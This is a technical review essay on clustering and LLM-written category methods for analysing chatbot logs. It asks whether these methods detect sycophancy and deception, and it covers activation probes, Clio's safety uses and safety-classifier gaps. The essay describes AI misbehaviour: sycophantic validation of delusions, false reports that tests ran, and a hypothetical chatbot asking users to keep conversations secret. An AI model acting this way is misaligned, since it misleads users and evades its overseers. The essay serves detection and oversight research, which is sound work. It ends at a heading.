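No published study seems to report what share of a model's proposed categories are invented. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, a 2025 user study, warns that models working without supervision may hallucinate topics, but it gives no rate. The faults its participants noticed were misfiled documents, such as a proposal about Medicaid, the US health programme, placed under a broad category where it didn't belong.

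In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a small comparison of interview analyses, language models produced ten main categories, and nine of them had a counterpart in the human analysis. The exception, "Ethical Considerations", wasn't necessarily invented, because the human coder may have missed the theme or filed it elsewhere. One in ten is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of invented categories in this study than to an estimate.

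Agreement was much lower in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), which compared human and model-written categories of errors in generated text. Another model scored how well the descriptions matched. GPT-4o and Gemini received scores between 0.32 and 0.42 on real data and between 0.62 and 0.71 on synthetic data. A low score can mean that the model invented categories or that it divided real errors differently than people did. The higher scores on synthetic data are a reason to be careful with results such as Clio's 94%, which was measured on conversations that Claude had written.

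*COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement of how well descriptions fit their clusters. It built hierarchies from 256 user prompts and had GPT-5.4 Mini estimate how much of the information in each description was supported by the prompts under it. EvalTree, which applies k-means repeatedly and then names the clusters, scored 22.6 out of 100. The paper's own method, which pairs similar prompts and describes what each pair has in common before moving up a level, scored 41.7.

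These scores don't mean that 77% of EvalTree's categories are false. EvalTree describes the capabilities a prompt calls for, which the prompt may not mention, and the average includes high-level categories that cover very different prompts. But both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the descriptions, so using a fairly recent model doesn't guarantee that a description fits its cluster.

Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that a method could score very well by calling every cluster "solving a problem". They therefore also measure specificity, which is

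$$S = E_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{out}},$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average support from members of the cluster and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the average support from similar texts outside it. For the two refusals among the six replies, "declines to help" has full support inside the group and none outside it, so $S = 1$. "Is polite" has full support in both places, so $S = 0$.

### Checks to run before trusting the categories

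Testing the descriptions on held-out texts, which the model didn't see when it wrote them, shows whether the categories apply beyond the original sample. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), a model wrote labels for 64 clusters and then sorted held-out texts using only those labels. It chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. Reading some of the 44% it misplaced should show whether the clusters were mixed, the labels overlapped or the model misjudged the texts.

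A category whose description fits none of the held-out texts may be invented or just rare. If none of 2,000 random texts match, the category could still apply to up to about 0.15% of the corpus (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

Blind matching by people catches mistakes that two models share. They should see fresh random members of each cluster, not the examples the model used to name it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found its cluster names largely faithful, but its annotators saw up to ten posts chosen in the same way as those used to write the names. Such a check can reveal a name that summarizes the sampled posts badly, but it can't reveal whether those posts represent the cluster. The annotators in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) likewise saw the papers and journals that had determined the label. Two of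 them chose the same label out of four for 38 of 50 clusters, which measures their agreement, not their accuracy.

The wrong options should come from neighbouring clusters, because random ones are too easy to reject. Raters should also have a "none of these" option that they feel free to use. Wan and colleagues offered one when they tested label accuracy, but told raters to use it as little as possible, so raters could still choose a poor label because the others were worse.

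An analyst can test the assigner by adding several plausible descriptions that should fit nothing in the corpus, such as "threatens the user", and counting how often the assigner matches them to a text. Someone then reads the matched texts to confirm that the matches are wrong. Testing five such descriptions on 2,000 texts takes 10,000 judgments, which would cost about $3 at the 2024 prices used earlier.

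Together with some human labels, the result can also correct the counts. If the assigner wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the texts that don't fit a description and finds a share $r$ of those that do, then an observed share $q$ implies a true share of

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

Suppose the assigner accepts planted descriptions for 2% of texts and finds 61% of the real cases. If it assigns 3% of texts to a category, about 1.7% of texts actually belong there. If it assigns 2%, the category could be entirely invented, even though it would contain 2,000 conversations in a corpus of 100,000. Both rates vary between descriptions, as with the athletes and artists, so an important category needs its own human-labelled sample.

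## Can these methods recover sycophantic and deceptive behaviour?

Most of the goals discussed so far, such as grouping texts by country, language or intent, depend on what a reader can find in a single text. Whether a reply is sycophantic or deceptive also depends on facts outside it, such as what the user believes or what the system did. Language models recognise fairly blatant sycophancy when they read the whole exchange. But none of the studies below compares written descriptions with embedding clustering on the same labelled replies, so it's unclear which approach would recover these behaviours better.

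### What does the method need to read?

The six chatbot replies were easy cases because several of them repeat the user's claim. A real chatbot might just answer, "You're right, I had that backwards." That could be sycophantic or honest, depending on whether the user was right, which the reply doesn't show. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) therefore counts an answer as sycophantic only if it matches the wrong claim in the prompt, and puts other wrong answers in a separate category. Applying this rule requires the user's claim and the correct answer as well as the reply. Similarly, nobody can tell whether "A masterpiece" is excessive praise without reading the poem.

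When a question has no correct answer, even the whole exchange may not be enough to reveal sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and tells a tenant that rent control keeps families in their homes. Both replies are defensible, so the sycophancy shows only when someone compares them. The guidelines for identifying sycophancy in *Less is Enough* (2026) cover chatbots that give opposite answers to users who introduce themselves differently. To look for this behaviour, an analyst has to ask the same question with two different introductions and treat the two exchanges as one text.

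Identifying deception requires evidence of what the system knew or did. If a coding assistant reports that all the tests passed, the tool records may show that they did, that some failed, or that the assistant never ran them. If a tool wrongly reported a pass, the assistant's statement is false but honest. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for often confusing a model's lack of knowledge with deception. Where no records exist, researchers can look for contradictions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats inconsistent answers to a question and its follow-up as a sign of deception, although a confused model could also contradict itself.

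The table shows what each approach could plausibly separate given three kinds of input. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, not measurements.

| Input | Clustering embeddings | Written descriptions and an assigner |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | Tone and stock phrases, such as apologies and praise | Tone, and false statements that the assigner recognises |
| Full exchange | Agreement and disagreement, if they affect the vector more than the subject does | Accepting a false claim, abandoning a correct answer, praising poor work |
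| Exchange with evidence | Probably little more, unless a model first summarises any conflict | Claims that tool records or known facts contradict |

### Extra context can bury the behaviour

An assigner needs the extra context, but adding it can make an embedding less sensitive to the behaviour. Suppose an embedding model averages its token vectors, and the honest and sycophantic versions of an exchange differ in only $m$ of their $n$ tokens. If the other token vectors stay the same, the distance between the two versions is

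$$\lVert v - v' \rVert = \frac{m}{n}\, d,$$

where $d$ is the length of the average difference between the $m$ pairs of token vectors. With 20 differing tokens, the distance is $0.4d$ for a reply of 50 tokens and $0.04d$ for an exchange of 500. If a tool log brings the total to 5,000 tokens, it falls to $0.004d$. Real models compute each token's vector in context, so the loss may be smaller. But the subject affects tokens throughout the exchange, so the distances between subjects should shrink much less.

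An assigner doesn't average the text in this way. A single contradiction can determine its answer, although the assigner may well miss one in a long log.

Clio's facet step offers a way around the problem for embeddings. A language model could be asked whether the assistant's claims about its work match the tool records, and one answer might be, "The assistant said it ran the tests, but the records contain no test run." K-means would then group these short answers instead of whole logs. However, it would only be grouping contradictions that the language model had already found.

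### How much do the words give away?

How much a model's wording reveals about its sycophancy varies by model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared classifiers that use a reasoning model's text with probes that use its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The probes did 15.2% better on Llama-8B, but the text classifiers did 8.7% better on Falcon-H1R. A method that clusters or judges text could therefore find sycophancy in one model and miss much of it in another.

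The words of a reply may reveal very little about whether it is deceptive. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a word-frequency classifier scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, on replies from two models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. *Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that deception detectors often fail on kinds of lie they weren't built for, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. In that case, changing the embedding or assigner prompt can't help, because the input lacks the necessary information.

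### Clustering planted sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, came closest to a direct test. They wrote 948 situations in which a user puts social pressure on a chatbot, and ran each on Gemma-2 with four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each gave the model a different persona, which agreed with people out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. K-means on the model's activations recovered the four conditions perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.

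GPT-4o-mini, judging only the text of the replies, named the right condition 57.8% of the time. It recognised 72.0% of the approval-seeking replies, which contained obvious flattery, 48.6% of the warm ones, and 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones, about what guessing among the five labels would give. If the four conditions count equally towards the 57.8%, it recognised about 92% of the neutral replies. A reply that gives in to avoid conflict but passes for neutral is a problem for any method that relies on text, even if the goal is only to separate sycophantic replies from honest ones, not to identify the persona.

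The perfect score doesn't show that k-means would find sycophancy in a company's chat logs. The researchers clustered activations, which are available only to someone who can run the model and record its internal state. They also subtracted a baseline first:

$$\delta = a_{\text{persona}} - a_{\text{neutral}},$$

where both activations come from the same situation. Before the subtraction, the situations dominated the vectors, and the persona made only a small difference. Ordinary logs don't include a neutral version of every conversation.

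The clusters may also reflect the system prompts as much as the behaviour, because the persona was in the model's context when Jain and colleagues recorded its activations. To address this, they used situations that create the pressure without a persona, and a linear probe identified the type of sycophancy with 96.7% accuracy. But the probe was trained on labels, and if each type of sycophancy came from a different kind of situation, it could have detected the situation instead of the response.

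Analysts could try the same subtraction with text embeddings. They would ask the chatbot the user's question again without the user's opinion, embed both replies, and cluster the differences between the vectors. In the imaginary two-dimensional embedding, both replies have the same subject coordinate, so subtraction removes it and leaves only the difference in behaviour. This takes one extra reply per conversation, and it would also reveal chatbot opinions that change with the user. Whether it works with real embeddings is an open question.

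Another experiment on activations shows why clustering would need such help with some models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) generated conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the chatbot corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. Gemma-3-12B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled whether the chatbot had given in. For both models, linear probes on the activations detected each type of sycophancy they were trained on with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random firm one, so guessing gives 0.5.

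The task was easier than it would be on ordinary conversations, because a model had cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the chatbot gave in. More importantly, the user in the factual conversations was always wrong, so every agreement was sycophantic and the probes only had to detect agreement. They never had to distinguish sycophantic agreement from agreement with a user who was right. *Token-Level Diagnosis* has the same limitation, since it includes only prompts with an incorrect claim.

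Even on this easier task, clustering could fail where the probes succeeded. The direction that best separated sycophantic from firm replies accounted for 84.7% of the variance in Llama's activations but only 0.1% in Gemma's. In the two-dimensional example, k-means groups by subject even though behaviour accounts for about 4% of the variance. With only 0.1%, as in Gemma, k-means would almost certainly fail to separate the sycophantic replies, however well a probe could detect them. In Llama, it might well find them.

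Sycophancy also does not always form a single cluster. In Llama, a probe trained on giving in about facts did poorly on giving in about opinions, with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.91 in Gemma. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) similarly found that sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, with poor transfer between them. Deception showed no such clear pattern. Written descriptions have an advantage here because "tells the user what they want to hear" can cover two behaviours that lie far apart in the vector space. With k-means, the analyst would have to notice that the two clusters belong together.

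There is less evidence that clustering can recover deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* plotted the internal states of gemma-2-9b-it and found that inconsistent answers were concentrated in particular clusters, but in a Llama model they were spread across many. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, exaggeration and forgery. Grouping the probes by how similarly they scored the same texts produced five groups. A proposer could likewise write several descriptions of deception that sound different but fit the same texts, which is another reason to check the overlap between columns of the assigner's matrix.

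### Embeddings with named features

With some newer embeddings, the analyst can choose which properties affect the distance between texts. These embeddings use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to correspond to a concept that a person can name. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used Llama 3.3 70B to process texts and recorded how strongly each feature responded. To cluster by tone, for example, it kept only the features whose labels concerned tone.

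The method worked well on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they were about the past, present or future. It recovered each property more precisely than a general embedding or INSTRUCTOR, both of which produced topic clusters. But on real tweets with labels for sentiment or emotion, none of these methods matched the labels well. The researchers suggest that a model may have many features for sadness and few for surprise, so clustering could split the sad tweets before it separates them from the surprised ones.

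The paper mentions finding sycophantic replies as a possible use but doesn't report testing it. But in its search for replies in which a model was stuck in a loop, a general embedding found a text about repetitive loops, while the sparse-autoencoder features found a text that repeated itself. A search for flattery might similarly find replies that flatter instead of replies that discuss flattery.

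However, a method can detect flattering language without detecting sycophancy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) identified a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It responds to fawning dialogue, such as a toast to "the honest, greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero". The feature might respond to a reply calling a poem "A masterpiece" whether the poem was clumsy or brilliant. An analyst looking for deception should also check which features are available, because the supplier of the autoencoder used for *Interpretable Embeddings* had removed many that it considered harmful.

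The earlier results on intent and writing style are even weaker evidence, because a reader can recognise a rhyme or a request for help from the text alone. Neither experiment tested whether a method can compare a reply with what the user said, let alone with a tool log.

### Real conversations: selecting first, clustering afterwards

The largest study of sycophancy in real conversations used clustering, but not to discover the behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace users' own value judgments, or lead users to act against their values. The analysis had four steps:

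1. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on written scales from "none" to "severe".
3. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the relevant behaviour of the user and the chatbot.
4. K-means grouped embeddings of these summaries, and a language model described each group.

The first two steps resemble an assigner applying descriptions that people wrote in advance. These steps gave 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million, a rating of severe potential to distort beliefs. K-means then showed the forms this took. In one cluster, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that governments or relatives were secretly persecuting them, and in another it confirmed their beliefs that they were prophets or divine beings.

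Sharma and colleagues also estimated how common different mechanisms were among 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Sycophantic validation was the most common, ahead of false precision about things nobody can know. Outright fabrication was rare. Claude Opus 4.5 made these judgments from 132 cluster descriptions, not from individual conversations. If a description mentions sycophantic validation, every conversation in that cluster counts towards the total, including any that don't fit.

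Screening conversations before clustering them limits what the clusters can show. The screening step removed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings on any scale, so these never reached k-means. The detailed analysis also left out the "mild" level, which includes sycophancy about minor errors, so everyday flattery hardly appears in these clusters.

Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human labels, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels, and a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

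Clustering did reveal one pattern that the scales weren't designed to catch, in which users made the chatbot call them "Master". These conversations appeared in some of the clusters for a scale that measured whether users treated the chatbot as an authority. The classifier had selected them by mistake, as the cluster descriptions showed. An analyst using any method that selects texts first could cluster the selected texts to find similar mistakes.

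*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) also judged replies before clustering them. GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply in a simulated conversation made the user's crisis worse, and nested k-means then sorted embeddings of the harmful replies into types of failure. Clustering had an even smaller role in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), where it sorted users' requests for advice into 12 groups, and the researchers kept five that concerned personal matters without a correct answer. It was not used to identify sycophantic replies.

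For comparison, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) clustered vectors based on a model's activations without first choosing a behaviour to look for. The clusters that stood out were about formatting, length, refusals and contaminated training examples.

### Could the assigner mistake flattery for helpfulness?

An assigner is usually a chatbot, and developers may have trained it partly on the preferences of people who like flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. A preference model, which scores replies to help train chatbots, also sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. An assigner with a similar bias might label a sycophantic reply as warm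 and supportive.

But choosing the better of two replies is a different task from deciding whether a description is true. A model that rates a reply highly may still answer correctly when asked whether the chatbot dropped a correct answer after the user objected. Descriptions should therefore name something the chatbot did, such as "accepts a claim that the reference answer contradicts", rather than require an opinion of the reply, as "is unhelpfully agreeable" does. The assigner can then compare the reply with the reference answer. Supplying that answer also helps when the assigner doesn't know that the user's claim is false.

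Direct checks of model judges are fairly encouraging for blatant cases. In the experiment by Baez and colleagues, GPT-5's labels matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 conversations. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence. When Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo GPT-4o-mini's judgments, the two models' labels had a kappa of 0.67 and their sycophancy scores correlated at 0.95. Yet Claude was right only 57.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini. Some of the errors were probably unavoidable, because a reply may contain no trace of the persona behind it. But models from different developers can agree closely and both be wrong, so using one to propose descriptions and another to assign texts to them doesn't remove the need for human labels.

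Labelled pairs can show how large the problem is. Each pair would contain the same reply after a false claim and after a true one, so that only the first is sycophantic. Suppose the assigner accepts the description "accepts a false claim" for 80% of the sycophantic exchanges and 10% of the honest ones. If it then accepts the description for 15% of a corpus, the correction from the previous section gives a true share of about 7%, less than half the raw count. The correction assumes that the assigner makes mistakes at the same rates on the pairs as on the corpus. If the sycophancy is more blatant in the pairs than in real conversations, the assigner will miss more real cases than the calibration suggests.

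The people who label the pairs may also like flattery, so claims with known answers are the safest place to start. For opinions, they could label whether the chatbot's answer changes with the user's stated view, without judging whether the reply is good.

A trained direction in a model's activations could also replace the assigner. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used such directions to separate sycophantic, neutral and rejecting replies. The same text always gets the same score, but someone has to know what to train the direction on, and a direction is harder to check than a written description.

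### A proposed test

The experiment proposed here would compare the approaches on 1,200 exchanges covering every combination of eight subjects, such as medicine, history and code, and six kinds of behaviour. Each kind of misbehaviour would have an honest control in which the chatbot uses the same words.

| Misbehaviour | Honest control with the same reply |
|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
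| Praises poor work | Praises good work |
| Says it checked a source when the log shows it didn't | Says it checked a source when the log shows it did |

The test would use 25 exchanges for each combination of subject and behaviour. Every method would receive the same text, number of groups and goal, which could be to group the exchanges by how the assistant treats the user and whether its statements are justified. The methods should include k-means on a current general embedding, k-means on a current instruction-tuned embedding, a Clio-style facet followed by k-means, Propose-Assign-Select and TnT-LLM.

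Each method would run separately on the reply alone, the full exchange, and the full exchange with evidence. Because the replies match, no method should distinguish misbehaviour from its control using the reply alone. If one does, the texts contain an unintended clue. The full exchange should be enough for the first two rows of the table, as long as it includes the work the chatbot praises. Distinguishing misbehaviour from its control in the third row requires the log.

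A single overall score would be misleading. A method that separated agreement, praise and reports of checking from one another, but not the honest cases from the dishonest ones, would produce three groups of 400. Its adjusted Rand index against the six reference groups would be 0.57, which looks respectable even though the method would have detected no misbehaviour. The index should therefore be calculated separately for each row of the table, using only that row's 400 exchanges, which would give this method a score of 0 on all three rows.

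If k-means misses a distinction, a linear probe trained on the embeddings would show whether they contain it. If Propose-Assign-Select fails, giving the assigner six correct descriptions would show whether the assigner or the proposer caused the failure. With 30 candidate descriptions and 1,000 tokens per exchange, one matrix would cost about $10 at the 2024 prices used earlier, so five runs per method are affordable. Writing and checking the exchanges would take most of the effort.

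The main set needs to be supplemented with honest mistakes, in which the chatbot repeats false information from a source it did check, to test whether a method confuses error with deception. It also needs pairs of exchanges with users who hold opposite views, to test whether a method detects sycophancy about opinions. Because identical replies are artificial, the researchers should repeat the comparison on chatbots' own replies, labelled by people.

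If the instruction-tuned embedding matched Propose-Assign-Select on the full exchange, there would be little reason to compute a matrix of judgments to find sycophancy of this kind. If only the Clio-style method matched Propose-Assign-Select, the benefit would come from having a language model read each exchange when prompted with the right question, and it would matter much less whether the descriptions were written before or after the groups were formed.

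## Can they find rare behaviour that nobody asked about?

The test proposed in the previous section names every kind of behaviour in advance, but an analyst may also want to find behaviour that nobody listed. A goal can make this harder, because it directs the proposer towards one property of the texts and away from the rest.

Suppose that in one conversation out of 1,000, a chatbot asks the user to keep the conversation secret. Nobody expects this, so nobody has written a description for it. A corpus of 100,000 conversations would contain 100 of these requests. An analyst would want to know about them but could easily miss them.

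### Narrow goals, broad goals and no goal

The table shows what would probably happen to the secrecy requests under three different goals.

| Goal | Likely categories | Secrecy requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Group by type of flattery" | Praise for the user's work, praise for the user's character | Fit no category |
| "Group by anything unusual in how the assistant acts" | Odd refusals, sudden changes of language | Get a category if the proposer sees and notices them |
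| None | Medicine, code, poetry | End up under their subjects |

If the goal is only to find types of flattery, the method will miss the secrecy requests even if it works perfectly, because the proposer should ignore anything that isn't flattery. Low coverage wouldn't raise suspicion either, since most replies contain no flattery.

The broad goal encourages the proposer to describe the requests, but "unusual" is hard to apply. A description has to be true or false of a single text, and whether a reply is unusual depends on the other replies. For example, an answer in Latin is odd in most corpora but normal on a website for learning Latin. The proposer therefore has to name the behaviour itself, as in "asks the user to keep the conversation secret". If it writes "acts strangely", the assigner has to guess what is normal. The proposer may also overlook habits it shares with the chatbot, which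 is a reason to use one from another developer.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with a broad question, such as whether a log contains any errors, before looking for specific patterns, such as Python syntax errors. It also suggests giving the model an "other" category and asking it to explain each use. An analyst studying flattery could group these explanations, which would make a behaviour such as asking for secrecy easier to notice than in the full conversations.

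Even when nobody states a goal, the similarity measure used to cluster embeddings acts as one, so the categories don't come from the data alone. When the INSTRUCTOR embeddings failed on every goal except topic, Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had an "inductive bias" towards topics. If the secrecy requests occur in conversations about medicine, code and poetry, k-means will probably divide them by subject, as it did with the six replies.

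### The chance of seeing an example

Even with a suitable goal, the proposer needs to see the behaviour. If it occurs in a share $p$ of the texts, a random batch of $T$ texts contains at least one example with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^T.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the chance that the proposer gets at least one example is 18%, and the chance that it gets two or more is less than 2%. It needs about 3,000 texts for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

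A single example in a prompt may still get no category. Propose-Assign-Select generates eight descriptions per prompt, so with 200 texts in the prompt, each description would cover 25 texts on average. Four prompts produce about 30 candidate descriptions. There is a 55% chance that at least one of the four prompts contains a secrecy request, but a 7% chance that any of them contains two.

TnT-LLM reads more texts but has a similar problem. The original experiment used about 5,750 summaries in batches of 200. A sample that size would almost certainly include a secrecy request, but there is only about a 40% chance that at least one batch would contain two. If the model leaves out a request in one batch, it has no record of it when another appears in a later batch. The limit of 10 or 25 categories also makes it less likely to add a category for one text. EvoTaxo saves suggested edits from earlier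 texts, but it needs at least ten similar edits, which would take about 10,000 conversations at this rate.

In Propose-Assign-Select, a rare category can also disappear at the selection step. Covering the 100 secrecy requests lowers the loss by at most 100, while covering another 2% of the corpus lowers it by 2,000. With only eight places, the method will nearly always choose the larger category. Wang and colleagues leave discovering "minority clusters" to future work.

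A candidate description keeps its column in the assigner's matrix even if the method doesn't select it. An analyst looking for rare behaviour should therefore read the candidates that fit only a few texts. Many of the matches will be wrong. If 100 of 100,000 conversations show the behaviour and the assigner wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it will return about 1,000 false matches along with the 100 real ones. Reading these 1,100 conversations is a lot of work, but far less than reading all 100,000.

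### When does k-means separate a small group?

K-means includes every text, so it can't miss the secrecy requests by failing to sample them. But it can absorb them into larger clusters. Suppose $n$ secrecy requests lie close together in a cluster with $m$ other conversations, and the means of the two groups are a distance $d$ apart. Giving the requests their own cluster lowers the total squared distance by

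$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,d^2.$$

K-means could instead use the extra cluster to split some other cluster of $M$ conversations in half. If the means of the halves are $e$ apart, this lowers the total by $Me^2/4$. Separating the secrecy requests is the better choice only if

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,d^2 > \frac{M}{4}\,e^2.$$

With 100 requests, $d$ must be more than five times $e$ if clusters hold about 10,000 conversations, but only 1.1 times $e$ if they hold about 400. A corpus of 100,000 conversations would have about 10 of the larger clusters or 250 of the smaller ones, so a small group usually needs a large $k$ to get its own cluster.

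With a larger $k$, the analyst has more cluster names to read. Clio's hierarchy makes the names easier to read, but the analyst can miss an unusual cluster inside a broad category.

The calculation also assumes that the secrecy requests lie close together. If their vectors mostly reflect subject matter, increasing $k$ will divide medicine and code more finely without bringing the requests together. A Clio-style facet question could help, such as "Did the assistant do anything the user hadn't asked for?" But that question is itself a broad goal, and the model answering it still has to detect the request.

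### Making rare texts easier to find

One remedy is to remove the texts that already have a category and propose again from the rest, as Propose-Assign-Select does in its later rounds. Wang and colleagues report 66% coverage for their open-ended corpora. At that level, removing the covered texts would raise the share of secrecy requests from 0.1% to 0.29%, as long as none of the selected descriptions fit those requests. A batch of 200 remaining texts would then have a 45% chance of containing at least one. At 95% coverage, the share would rise to 2% and the chance to 98%.

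Repeating the proposal step recovers missed categories. On the DBpedia encyclopaedia entries, macro F1 was 60% after one round and 71% after five. But that corpus has only 14 classes, so this isn't evidence that extra rounds find a category as rare as one text in 1,000. Extra rounds also help much less when the goal is narrow. If the goal is to find types of flattery and the descriptions cover 5% of the corpus, removing those texts hardly changes the share of secrecy requests, and the next prompt is still about types of flattery.

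Another remedy is to draw the same number of texts from each embedding cluster. Suppose the corpus has 200 clusters and each batch contains one text from every cluster. A text in a cluster of size $s$ then has a $1/s$ chance of selection, compared with 1/500 in an ordinary random batch of 200, so texts in clusters smaller than 500 appear more often. If the 100 secrecy requests form their own cluster, every batch will contain one. If they are spread evenly over subject clusters of average size, the chance that a batch contains at least one is about 18%, the same as for a random batch. Sampling equally from clusters therefore helps only when the embedding separates the rare texts to some extent.

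An analyst can also look for categories within categories. Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, applied TnT-LLM recursively to summaries of 182,330 WildChat conversations, producing 28 topics and 455 subtopics. Some subtopics under sport are tiny, with three conversations for volleyball and two for golf. Dividing the corpus first makes golf much easier to find, because it makes up about one in 2,400 of the subtopic labels under sport but only about one in 91,000 of all conversations.

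This result is limited evidence that the method can find unexpected behaviour. A language model could have listed golf as a sport without reading either conversation, but it couldn't do the same for behaviour that nobody has thought of. The taxonomy also describes what people used the chatbot for, not how the chatbot responded. This is true even of its subtopic for "developer mode" and policy-breaking requests, which has 456 conversations.

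Outside information, such as which answers were wrong or how users rated a conversation, can narrow the search further. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests whether different methods can find known patterns in a model's mistakes. One method gives GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asks what they have in common. Another uses D5 to contrast them with the questions the model got right, and a third clusters embeddings and has a language model describe the clusters. A pattern that causes mistakes is more common among the mistakes than in the full dataset. Similarly, if all 100 secrecy requests were among 5,000 conversations that users had rated poorly, their share would rise from 0.1% to 2%. This wouldn't help if users liked being told a secret and rated those conversations well.

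*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes a case where an outside signal, a low score, helped researchers find a problem before they had a description of it. Models did unexpectedly badly on a hacking exercise, so the researchers read a small number of transcripts and found that models were refusing. The wording of the refusals varied, especially between generations of models, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords.

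### Clio's safety uses

The best evidence that clustering can reveal patterns nobody asked about comes from Anthropic's use of Clio in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio formed a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating to abuse the service, and removed them.

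An assigner would have had trouble finding this scheme because it judges one text at a time, and each request was an ordinary marketing task. The requests were suspicious because there were so many similar ones, which clustering shows directly. Clio also grouped sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. Tamkin and colleagues say that simpler text matching would have missed several of the schemes they found. But the keyword and role-play clusters were both large, so they don't show that Clio can find rare behaviour.

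Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen risks around major events. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. Staff used the results to improve safety measures and act against accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues don't describe any specific discovery. Before that year's US elections, Anthropic clustered conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

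A third use was to find gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half the variation in the other. The researchers could look for mistakes in the clusters where the two measures disagreed.

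| Type of mistake | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless conversations flagged | Advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons |
| Harmful conversations missed | Translations of sexually explicit text, unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes (only 31% flagged) |

For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct. These ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.84 on 200 conversations, so they are good but not perfect. When the ratings and the classifiers disagree, someone still has to read the conversations to see which is wrong. The comparison also can't reveal a harm that both miss, because the cluster containing it would have a low rating and few flags.

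Nearly all these findings are about what users did. The computer-use run could have revealed unexpected actions by Claude, but the published description covers only safety measures, harms and accounts.

### Small clusters and single cases

In ordinary runs, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, because describing what a few people asked could identify them. A model then removes remaining clusters whose summaries contain private information. These privacy steps also remove the small clusters where rare behaviour is most likely to be visible. If all 100 secrecy requests came from one account, Clio would discard their cluster for having too few accounts, even if it had enough conversations.

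Safety runs skip both steps because staff need to find individual accounts and act against them. Since staff can link the results to accounts, Anthropic gives access to only a few people.

Even without a minimum cluster size, k-means still puts a single extreme conversation in the cluster with the nearest mean, where the name will probably describe the other members. Tamkin and colleagues therefore say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Rating each conversation separately suits this task better, because one high score is enough to attract attention, provided the rating scale covers the behaviour.

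They also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. The summary may omit it, k-means may put it in a larger cluster, the cluster's name may not mention it, or the analyst may not open the cluster. If the behaviour has an 80% chance of getting through each of these four stages, and the chances are independent, the analyst will notice it only 41% of the time.

Once someone has described a behaviour, an assigner can check a random sample for it, which can give an upper limit on how common it is. Finding nothing strange in a Clio run doesn't establish such a limit for behaviour that nobody has described.

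### Looking for unexpected behaviour by the model

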